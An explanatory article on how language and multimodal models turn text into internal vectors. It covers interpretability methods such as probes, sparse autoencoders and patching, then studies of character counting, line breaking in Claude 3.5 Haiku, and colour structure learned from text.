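# How input modality shapes internal representations in language and multimodal models

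## How text becomes the internal state of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. A text-only model receives only text, both during training and in use. Multimodal models also accept other kinds of input, such as images or speech, and each kind of input is a *modality*. A common example is the vision-language model, which takes in images and text together and produces text.

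A text-only model receives no light or sound, but it can still produce sentences saying that lemons are yellow and trains are loud. This raises the questions of what information about the world its *internal state* contains, and how that state changes when developers add images. The internal state consists of the vectors (ordered lists of numbers) that the model computes while it processes an input. The sentence "The river broke its lower bank" can be used to show where those vectors come from.

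### From letters to vectors

A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Whole words make poor units because no list of words is complete. Neural translation systems around 2015 typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and needed a back-off dictionary for the rest. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, avoided this by adapting byte-pair encoding, a compression technique from the 1990s, to split words into smaller units.

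Their procedure starts from single characters plus a mark for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, joins the most frequent pair into one new symbol, and repeats this as many times as the designer chooses. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary. Their toy example learns from the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The merges join r to the end mark, then l to o, then lo to w, then e to the word-final r. The same merges divide "lower", which is not in the list, into "low" and "er".

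A vocabulary of that kind splits the example sentence into seven tokens: The, river, broke, its, low, er, bank. Real vocabularies are much larger. The text-only model gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and "lower" is very probably one of them. In practice, tokenizers split mainly rarer words and names.

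The model receives each token only as an integer, the token's number in the vocabulary. It does not receive the spelling, which matters for tasks about letters. The model uses the integer to pick one row from a large table, the embedding matrix. That row is the token's *embedding*, the vector that stands for the token when it enters the model. In gpt-oss-120b, each row has 2,880 numbers, and the whole table holds about 579 million. These make up roughly half a per cent of the model's 116.8 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

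The word "bank" gets the same row of the embedding matrix in a text about floods as in one about loans, whether it comes third or three-hundredth. The model therefore needs another source of information about position. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, adds a positional vector to each embedding, as *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) describes. gpt-oss uses rotary position embeddings, which leave the token's initial vector unchanged and encode position later, inside attention.

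### What each layer adds

The embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the vector at each token position that successive layers update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, and what one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it.

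gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, and each one contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update in two steps. If $x_i^{l-1}$ is the vector at position $i$ when it enters layer $l$, then

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

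(The equations leave out a step that rescales the vectors before each block.) The attention block takes the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward block takes only the vector at the current position. Information about "river" can therefore reach the position of "bank" only through attention.

Attention works through a number of *heads* that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at a position by three weight matrices and so produces three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. At "bank", the head takes the dot product of the current query with the key of every position so far, including its own. The dot product is large when two vectors point in similar directions. A function called softmax then converts these scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the head averages the value vectors according to those shares:

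$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a final matrix that maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. If one head gives "river" a share of 0.7, most of what it adds at "bank" is a transformed copy of information from the position of "river". Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, separately from the value and output matrices, which determine what information moves.

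Rotary position embeddings encode position when the head compares a query with a key. The head splits each of these vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the angle for pair $i$ at position $p$ as $p \cdot b^{-2i/d}$, where $b$ is a constant, typically 10,000, so earlier pairs rotate faster than later ones. In the dot product, only the difference between the two rotations remains, so the score between "river" and "bank" reflects that the tokens are five places apart and would be the same if the whole sentence appeared a page later. The head does not rotate the value vectors.

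The feed-forward block multiplies the current vector by a matrix to make it wider, applies a non-linear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original width. Ferrando and colleagues report one interpretation in which the block stores pattern detectors that each add their own vector to the residual stream to the extent that their pattern is present.

After the last layer, the *unembedding* matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The final vector at "er" gives the model's prediction for the token after "The river broke its lower".

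### Weights, current vectors and kept keys

When we say that a model interprets a new token in light of what it already has, "what it already has" could mean its weights, the vectors at the current position, or the keys and values it keeps from earlier tokens. These differ in how long they last and what can change them, as we can see when the model processes the token "bank".

Training on trillions of tokens sets a language model's weights, which then stay the same for every text the model processes. The weights store what the model has learned, including that rivers have banks and that banks lend money. OpenAI puts the knowledge cutoff of gpt-oss at June 2024, so information about later events can reach the model only through its input.

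The vectors at the current position last for one pass through the layers. When "bank" enters, its residual stream holds only the token's embedding, which is the same for both senses of the word. Each layer then adds to this vector, and by some layer it should differ between a text about rivers and one about mortgages. The next token starts a new stream from its own embedding.

When the model processes "bank", it reuses the keys and values it has already computed for "The", "river", "broke", "its", "low" and "er". The program that runs the model stores them in the KV cache. *Cartridges* (2025) explains that this works because each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so later tokens never change the earlier keys and values. The model first fills the cache from the prompt, then extends it token by token as it writes. Based on the sizes OpenAI publishes, gpt-oss-120b stores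 36,864 numbers per token. Half of its layers attend only to a window of 128 tokens, so they cannot use older entries.

If the earlier text had been about a savings firm, the weights and the embedding of "bank" would be the same. Only the stored keys and values would differ, and they would cause the vector at "bank" to begin to diverge at the first attention block. A model can use a fact from a user's message in the same way, without any change to its weights.

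Word order matters more for a language model than for a human reader, who can go back. In "The bank flooded when the river rose", the model computes its vectors at "bank" before "river" appears, and later text doesn't change them. A later position has to combine the information from both words.

The cache holds no information beyond what is in the residual stream, because fixed matrices compute its keys and values from that stream. Qasim and colleagues removed the cache from six models of between 135 million and 4 billion parameters and recomputed everything from scratch. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, each model produced the same 30 tokens as it had with the cache. This follows almost directly from the architecture, because the same text and weights must give the same keys and values, though the paper presents it as a surprise for engineers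 who try to compress the cache. Storing residual vectors instead would still save considerable memory. In Gemma 3-4B, the cache takes 136 KB per token, while one residual vector takes 5 KB.

### Tools for reading internal states

Researchers call a pattern in the internal state a *representation* when it carries information about something and later layers can use it. Both conditions need evidence, but some common tools test only whether the pattern carries the information.

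A **probe** is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal states. To test whether the state at "bank" distinguishes rivers from money, a researcher would collect a few hundred sentences for each meaning, save the vector at "bank" from one layer, train the classifier on some of these vectors and test it on the rest. Most probes are linear, which means they separate the two groups of vectors with a flat boundary. The researcher can treat the direction perpendicular to this boundary as a candidate for how the model represents the property. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but Ferrando and colleagues state explicitly that this is not evidence that the model uses it.

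**Nearest-neighbour search** takes a vector of unknown content and finds the vectors in a reference set that lie at the smallest angle to it. The results can depend heavily on the reference set. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the vectors that stand for parts of images in 15 vision-language models, and used GPT-5 to judge whether the neighbours described the image. When the search used the model's own embedding table, 32% of the vectors had an interpretable neighbour. When it used vectors that the language model had computed for words inside full captions, the share was 68%. The image vectors were the same in both searches, so the low figure was largely due to the reference set. Even when two vectors are close, later layers may treat them differently.

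The **logit lens** multiplies a vector from the middle of the model by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Applied at "er" in the example, it might give nothing sensible at layer 5 and "bank" at layer 25, which would show how the prediction develops across layers. It works less well in early layers, and in some models it fails to produce plausible predictions. It did worst in the LATENTLENS comparison, with 24%. The method is meant to find next-token predictions, but a vector can also contain a lot of other information.

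**Sparse autoencoders.** A single number in a vector seldom stands for a single thing. Models appear to pack more features into their vectors than the vectors have dimensions, which is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require researchers to decide beforehand what to look for, but they must work out afterwards what each direction stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly. The reconstruction is also imperfect, with an error of between 1% and 15% of the variance in one study that Ferrando and colleagues cite.

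None of these four methods touches the computation. The remaining two change the internal state and observe what happens to the output.

**Activation patching** copies a vector from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The guitar broke its lower", which has the same number of tokens as the river text and should lead to "string". The researcher saves the vector at "guitar" from some layer, then reruns the river text with the saved vector in place of the one at "river" in the same layer. If the prediction moves from "bank" towards "string", the vector at that layer carried information that later layers were using. If the prediction doesn't change, attention may already have copied the information to other positions in an earlier layer.

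**Ablation** removes something from the internal state, such as the output of one attention head or one direction in the residual stream. To remove a direction $u$ of length one, the researcher replaces $x$ with $x - (x \cdot u)\,u$, which leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The researcher can also set a whole component to zero or to its average value. Setting it to zero can push the model into a state it would never reach by itself, and any failure may then come from that unusual state rather than from the loss of the component. Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because later components sometimes make up for a missing one, which Ferrando and colleagues call self-repair.

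### Information that is present and information that is used

The presence of information about the prompt in a transformer's internal state is a very weak condition, because two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves this roughly as follows. The vector is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights, so the difference between two prompts' vectors is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with measure zero. It is not zero for all weights, because it is easy to construct weights that separate the two prompts. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the measure-zero set with probability one, and ordinary gradient descent does not move them into it.

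Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. They also recovered exact prompts from the internal states. Their algorithm, which needs the vectors at every position, tries each vocabulary token at the first position until one reproduces the observed vector, then moves on to the second. The theorem is limited to real numbers, whereas computers use finite-precision ones, a point that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also raises. Nikolaou and colleagues note that quantisation, which rounds numbers coarsely to save memory, could give two prompts the same vector. OpenAI releases gpt-oss in quantised form, with most of its weights at 4.25 bits each.

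If the last vector identifies the whole prompt, a powerful enough probe could in principle use it to work out anything that follows from the text, including whether the number of letters is prime. That would not be a good reason to conclude that the model represents this property. This is a good reason to keep probes simple and check them against a baseline. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual baseline, a control task in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same probe to predict those labels. A probe that does nearly as well on random labels has probably memorised the label for each word.

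Even a probe that passes this check can pick out the wrong thing. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the vectors into features, then ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating features from both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers. Ablating an equal number from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

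Those numbers come from one layer of one model on one type of question. The contrast also shrinks to 12.2% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues choose the features using half of the statements and test them on the other half. The order of the three groups is more reliable, because it was the same in every repetition.

A failed probe is also poor evidence that a model ignores something. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model that counts objects. In its middle layers, the vectors at the objects influenced the answer, although a linear probe could hardly read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe read the count well, but changing those vectors had no effect. In Chameleon-7B, which handles both text and images, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a full-width probe succeeded at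 every layer and therefore did not indicate where intervention would work. Intervening on a single layer had the strongest effect at layer 5.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) makes a more convincing case by combining both sorts of evidence. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line already has, although its input is a list of integers with no lengths attached. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). On closer inspection, they found that the model represents the count along a curve winding through six dimensions, rather than along a single straight line. When they removed those dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They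 also replaced the part of the vector that encoded the length of a 42-character line with the average for other lengths, and the model changed where it broke the line.

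## What a text-only model detects in its input

A text-only model receives a sequence of tokens, represented as integers. From these it has to infer many properties that human readers see directly on a printed page, such as the letters in each word and where each line ends. How well it does so varies a lot between tasks.

### Spelling and letter counting

The number of letters that a single integer replaces depends on the tokeniser. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Claude's tokeniser splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's split it into five.

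A model can still learn spellings from its training text, which contains dictionaries, typing errors and words written out letter by letter. A token has the same spelling in every context, so its embedding would be a natural place to store that spelling. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) tested this with a probe that tries to spell a token from its embedding alone, such as producing c, a, t, s from the vector for "cats". The paper concluded that language models implicitly learn which characters their tokens contain.

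*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that models could spell out single tokens, but a linear classifier could not extract the characters from those tokens' embeddings. The paper concludes that the embeddings do not hold this knowledge. If so, later layers must supply it. The choice of probe may explain part of the disagreement with the Spelling Bee results. The Spelling Bee probe is a small language model for characters, so it can learn which letters usually follow each other and guess some that the embedding does not contain.

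The best-known test of a model's knowledge of spelling asks how many r's there are in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading models of November 2025 answered correctly but failed on small variants, such as a misspelling with an extra r or a made-up word. It also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the original question. The reported failures come from a few attempts chosen to make models fail, so they don't show how common such failures are.

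*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) measured error rates in eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. One task was to give the number of characters in a word. Without written reasoning or worked examples, the models were right for 43 of 44 English words that form a single token, including "terminal". A model can therefore report a word's length from a single token ID if it learned that length in training. Accuracy fell to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Gemma4-31B also gave the wrong length for a three-token word, answering 11 for the ten letters of "undeclared", which is split into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

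Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so this decline could partly be an effect of length. Comparing English words with random strings of the same lengths gives better evidence. Tokenisers cut random strings into smaller pieces, with 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English words, which should make individual letters easier to recover. Across all six tasks, random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference, but the other 172 comparisons showed none.

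Tokenisation seems to matter less for counting a particular letter. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy on this task was strongly correlated with how often the letter occurs and more weakly with how the tokeniser splits the word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama, Qwen and Gemma models often compute the correct number internally but then fail to output it.

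Models that reason in writing can get around the problem by spelling the word out, which puts the separate letters in their context. In a trace from *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), the model does this for "strawberrry". It lists eleven letters, finds r at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10, and correctly counts four. In the same trace, it does worse with a spelling it has to recall, claiming that the ordinary "strawberry" has two r's when it has three.

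Written reasoning does not always help. In tests by Larni and colleagues, with four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was right about palindromes 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. No model did well at copying the characters between two given positions in a document of a few hundred words, and the best score with four examples was 6.75%.

### Models that read bytes

Another solution is to give up multi-character tokens. ByT5 reads text as bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store characters, and CANINE reads the characters themselves. Larni and colleagues describe both as more robust on character-level tasks but add that most deployed models do not work this way.

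At 3.2 characters per token, a byte model would need about three times as many positions for the same English words, which takes more computation because attention compares every position with all earlier ones. But the length of a line in plain English text would be the number of positions since the last line break, while a model with ordinary tokens has to estimate that length from tokens of different lengths.

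### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and a model that predicts such text also has to predict the line breaks. A model cannot learn the length of the current line once for each token, as it can a spelling. In a study that Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the correct line breaks with high probability at every width.

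One of their prompts has a limit of 50 characters, which the text never mentions. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the likely next word is "aluminum". Word by word, including spaces and the comma, the count rises from 7 to 12, 19, 26, 30, 35 and finally 42. If $i$ is this count, $k$ the line width and $j$ the length of the next word with its space, the model should break the line when

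$$j > k - i$$

Eight characters remain on the line, and " aluminum" takes nine, counting the leading space, so the correct prediction is a line break. In a parallel prompt, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is " tin", which takes four characters and fits.

The model gets the length of each token from its embedding. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of the same length, the averages for lengths 1 to 14 formed a rough circle. Attention heads in the first two layers then accumulate these lengths, though they don't keep an exact running total. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the previous line break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. The attention remaining on the line break therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line has so far.

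The head's output corresponds to that number of tokens multiplied by an average length of about four characters, corrected if the tokens the head attends to are longer or shorter than average. If "called" is the ninth token in its line, nine tokens of four characters would make 36, and the corrections would have to add the other 6 to reach 42.

A single head gives a crude estimate of the count, because it is informative only around the point where it shifts its attention away from the line break. One head shifts after about four tokens, and others shift earlier or later. Together, five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Attention contributes about four times as much to the count as the feed-forward blocks.

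The sum of these outputs is the curve through six dimensions that the previous section described. According to Gurnee and colleagues, a curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors have similar lengths. A straight line could only keep 150 counts far enough apart if the vectors for high counts were very long, and a separate dimension for every count would take up 150 dimensions. The count is still noisy at this depth, since probes after the second layer are typically off by 5 characters and "aluminum" is ruled out by only one. The representation becomes more precise in later layers.

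Next, the model has to compare the count with the line width. At each line break, it represents the length of the line that has just ended, on a similar curve. Some attention heads, which the study calls *boundary heads*, use the current count as the query and this stored width as the key. If $c_i$ is the vector for a count of $i$ and $w_k$ the vector for a width of $k$, the head's score is

$$s(i,k) = \frac{(W_Q c_i) \cdot (W_K w_k)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

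In the residual stream, the two curves are poorly aligned. Their cosine similarity peaks at only about 0.25, when $i = k$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ rotate the curves relative to each other, so that the similarity comes close to 1 and peaks where the count is slightly below the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whether the width is 50 characters or 120.

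The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous. For example, the first one that Gurnee and colleagues describe responds almost identically whether 5 or 17 characters remain. The model uses about three such heads in a layer, each peaking at a different distance from the limit, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter. At "called", the sum should indicate that about 8 characters remain.

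The line width is uncertain because each earlier line only narrows it to a range. The first line of the prompt has 49 characters, and the next word would have brought it to 53, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. The study doesn't establish how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate.

In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. This lets a single flat boundary separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary scored the line break above the non-break in 91% of pairs. The model appears to check only the word it is about to write, rather than lowering the probability of every word that would be too long.

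### Strings that mislead the count

Gurnee and colleagues noticed that attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attend to the string "@@" instead. Git diffs, which list changes to source code, use "@@" as a delimiter, and there it can make sense to start counting from it. If these heads do the counting, "@@" should also disturb the count in ordinary prose, which the researchers could test.

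Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the length of the line, made the heads divide their attention between the earlier line break and the new string. The model had previously predicted a line break next with a probability of 0.79, but it no longer did so after the insertion. Of 180 different character pairs tested in the same positions, most lowered this probability moderately and left the line break as the top prediction. A few had a large effect, mostly pairs that are common in code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention away from the earlier line break generally disrupted the prediction more.

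The effect also appeared when the model was asked directly which of two lines was shorter. The model could judge a line containing "@@" to be shorter than it was, but when the text after "@@" was longer than the entire other line, the model chose the other line as the shorter one. We would expect this if the model starts counting at "@@".

### What open models confirmed

Outsiders cannot examine the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it matters whether open models also track character counts. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often models predicted the line breaks, and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the character count.

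| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer for the probe | R² at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 |
| GPT-2 (range over the family for line breaks) | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 0.363 |

Most of these models represent the count, and its average vectors again form a helix-like curve. Anthropic's Claude models can also accept images, but Pythia, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, another model in the study, accept only text. A model can therefore learn to track the length of a line without training on images.

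Unlike in Haiku, the best layer was never among the first two, and three dimensions captured most of the curve. GPT-2 did badly even in its largest version, which is bigger than Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects that the training data is responsible but did not test this. A readable count is also not enough for a model to predict line breaks well, since the probe did slightly better on the smaller of the two Pythia models, which predicted far fewer line breaks.

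T-Tech's probes cannot show that a model uses the count. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provided this evidence for Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. When they removed the three directions that contain the curve at layer 5, the model's line breaks moved much further from the correct positions. Removing three random directions had little or no effect.

A tidier curve, however, did not make the model much better. Todd and colleagues fine-tuned the model on line breaking, which reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6 but hardly changed the curve, whose fit to an ideal helix rose from 0.69 to 0.73. When they copied just the count's coordinates from the fine-tuned model into the original one, the original's error fell only to 12.9, so fine-tuning must have improved something besides the count.

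There is less independent evidence for the later steps. Both T-Tech and Todd and colleagues studied the count but did not trace the boundary heads or test the misleading strings. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) identifies a mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compares the current position with a target length and estimates how much is left. The model uses it, for instance, to write a sentence of a fixed length, and the geometry matches the earlier finding. However, two of the three authors also worked on the Claude study.

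### Eyes in drawings, in code and in prose

Text can contain pictures, either as ASCII art, in which keyboard characters form a drawing, or as SVG code, which lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2025), a set of short research notes, reports that the same features (directions found by a sparse autoencoder) respond to parts of such pictures and to prose about them.

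In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature was active on the eyes of an ASCII face, on the circles that represent eyes in an SVG face, and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. The researchers had removed all comments and labels from the drawings. The symbol "@" did not activate the feature on its own, but did after an underscore and a few slashes that suggest the top of a head. In SVG code, the feature responded to a circle as an eye only if an earlier circle had established the face, so it stopped responding when the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the code for the rest of the face.

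Some of the features' errors were also consistent with this explanation. In the code for a drawing of a dog, the researchers moved the curves that form the mouth away from the eyes. The mouth feature then responded most strongly to the dog's red collar, a rounded rectangle that could be a mouth in another drawing.

The researchers tested whether such features influence what a model draws. They gave a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face, asked for a similar one, and added or subtracted a feature's direction while the model wrote. Subtracting a "smile" feature produced a straight mouth and, at greater strength, a frown. Adding a "cat" feature produced ears and whiskers. The researchers had chosen these features based on how the features responded to ordinary sentences, so directions linked to words could also change the geometry of a drawing.

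Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. There are only a few examples, and the researchers have not investigated how the model computes the feature from the code. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts images, its features may also come partly from training on images. No published work appears to have repeated the test on the text-only models that reproduced the character count.

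### What "perceive" means in these studies

Gurnee and colleagues call the work of the early layers perception and compare the effect of "@@" to a visual illusion, though they claim no direct analogy with human vision. In their experiments, perceiving something means detecting a property of the text that no single token specifies. The 42-character length of the line about aluminum is such a property, and it carries no information about what aluminum looks like. The feature for eyes is closer to the content of a scene, but it responds to patterns of characters that depict or describe an eye. The model has therefore detected something about a drawing or a sentence, which doesn't require that an actual eye was present.

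## What training on text alone captures of colour, space and the senses

Text also carries information about how things look. Sighted people write that aluminum is silvery, dents easily and glints in the sun, and a text-only model trains on an enormous number of such sentences.

Models learn much of this information from the contexts in which words appear, rather than from explicit descriptions. Writers use "violet" and "purple" for many of the same flowers, fabrics and evening skies, whereas "olive" tends to appear near oil, trees and uniforms. A model trained to predict words from their context will therefore do better if it gives "violet" and "purple" similar vectors. In this way, the resemblance between two colours can shape the vectors of a model that has never received an image.

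Colour is a convenient test of how much a model learns from text alone, because researchers can compare its vectors for colour words with psychologists' measurements of how similar colours look to people.

### Three colour words in two spaces

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, made this comparison. (Grounding is whatever connects a word to the thing it is about.) For human perception they used CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Distances in it correspond roughly to how different two colours look. They converted each distance $d$ into a similarity:

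$$\text{sim} = e^{-0.001\,d^2}$$

The formula reflects the assumption that beyond a certain distance, moving two colours further apart does little to change how different they look. In the model, the similarity of two colour words is the correlation between their vectors.

Take violet, purple and olive. The distances and model similarities below are invented, to show the calculation.

| Pair | Colour distance | Colour similarity | Model similarity |
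|---|---|---|---|
| violet and purple | 20 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| purple and olive | 40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| violet and olive | 50 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The two similarity columns use different scales, so only the order of the pairs matters. Violet and purple are the most similar pair in both columns, ranking above both pairs with olive, which makes two agreements. The order of the two olive pairs differs between the columns, which makes one disagreement. Kendall's tau, the measure that Abdou and colleagues used, is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons. Here it is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

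### Colour words in BERT

Abdou and colleagues used the 18 most common colour words in a set of English colour names. Fifty-one people had named 330 colour chips, and each word's place in the colour space was the average position of the chips that people gave that name. The word vectors came from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models from 2018 to 2020 that learn by restoring hidden words or spotting replaced ones. The researchers put every colour word into the same simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", so that differences in context could not explain the results.

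In these sentences, tau reached 0.24 in BERT's best layer and 0.23 in ELECTRA's. The highest value in the study was 0.33, for RoBERTa with the colour word alone. These correlations are modest but unlikely to be chance, because shuffling the colours removed every significant correlation. Violet's nearest neighbours in BERT include purple, lavender, pink and orange, as they do in the colour space, and its furthest include aqua, olive, black and gray. The order within such groups did not consistently match the colour space. BERT therefore seems to capture which colours belong together better than finer differences between them.

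Much simpler methods captured some of the same structure. Counts of which words occur within three words of each other reached 0.17, and fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.23. Abdou and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining captures colour structure markedly better than simple methods. Their conclusion is fair for raw counts, but BERT scored barely higher than fastText.

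They also trained a linear map from word vectors to CIELAB coordinates. Its score, minus its score on shuffled colours, was between 0.70 and 0.78 for every method. This is probably weaker evidence, though it looks more impressive. The input for each chip was an average of the vectors for all the names people gave it, weighted by how many people chose each name. A chip that 30 people called blue and 21 called purple had a different input from one that 50 people called blue. Those proportions come from people looking at the chips, so a linear map could recover a good deal of the colour from them even if the word vectors contained no colour information.

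Abdou and colleagues found that colour words matched perception better when they modified many different nouns, and worse when they often appeared in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" or "Black Death". Appearing more often in plain statements like "the banana is yellow" made no significant difference. Warm colours also matched better than cool ones. The researchers suggest this is because warm colours more often belong to objects people talk about, while cool ones more often belong to the background.

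### Attaching words to directions and colours

A model could get all the distances between colour words right and still have no link between "red" and any particular colour. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples could supply that link. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 small grids written as text, with a 1 in one cell and zeros everywhere else. A grid with a 1 in the top right corner, for instance, had the label "northeast". After 20 labelled grids, the model had to label a new one.

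In a harder version, the examples covered only part of the domain. The model might get labelled grids for north, east and northeast, then have to name south, west or southwest. For colours, it got names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that specify amounts of red, green and blue light. The examples included the main colours and 57 others from one region, such as shades near red, and the test colours came from outside that region.

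GPT-3 could have memorised some of the answers, because many web pages list colour names with their codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated each domain. If the examples labelled east as "north", the right label for west became "south". This keeps the relations between the words but makes memorised answers wrong. In a third version they assigned the words at random, which destroys the relations too.

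| GPT-3's accuracy | True labels | Rotated labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up etc. in new grids | 45% | 44% | 16% |
| Compass directions in new grids | 43% | 46% | 18% |
| Left, right, up etc. without examples | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions without examples | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours without examples | 23% | 21% | 11% |

Rotation hardly changed the scores, which is good evidence that GPT-3 was using relations between the words. The GPT-2 models did little or no better than chance, which is 13% for eight compass directions. The largest of them has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

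Patel and Pavlick write that GPT-3's accuracy at naming colours was over 40%, but their table has 23%. The scoring was also lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". But GPT-3's wrong answers were often close. The colours it named were on average 96 units from the right one in RGB space, compared with 175 for a colour name picked at random.

The method only works for things that researchers can write down as text, such as a position in a grid, and not for something like the smell of coffee. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge this limit, and say that even writing a colour as three numbers may leave something out. Later studies have mostly tested thousands of words across a wider range of senses, rather than single domains, and their results have been more uneven.

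### How models and people rate words

Psychologists have asked large groups of people to rate words on scales, such as how pleasant "flower" is or how strongly people experience it by smell. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nearly the same instructions for 4,442 English words on 18 scales. Seven scales concern emotion, salience (how exciting, large or gendered a word's meaning is) and how concrete or easy to imagine the meaning is. The other eleven cover six senses, including sensations inside the body, and actions with five parts of the body.

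Xu and colleagues averaged four runs of each model and correlated its ranking of the words with the average human ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.
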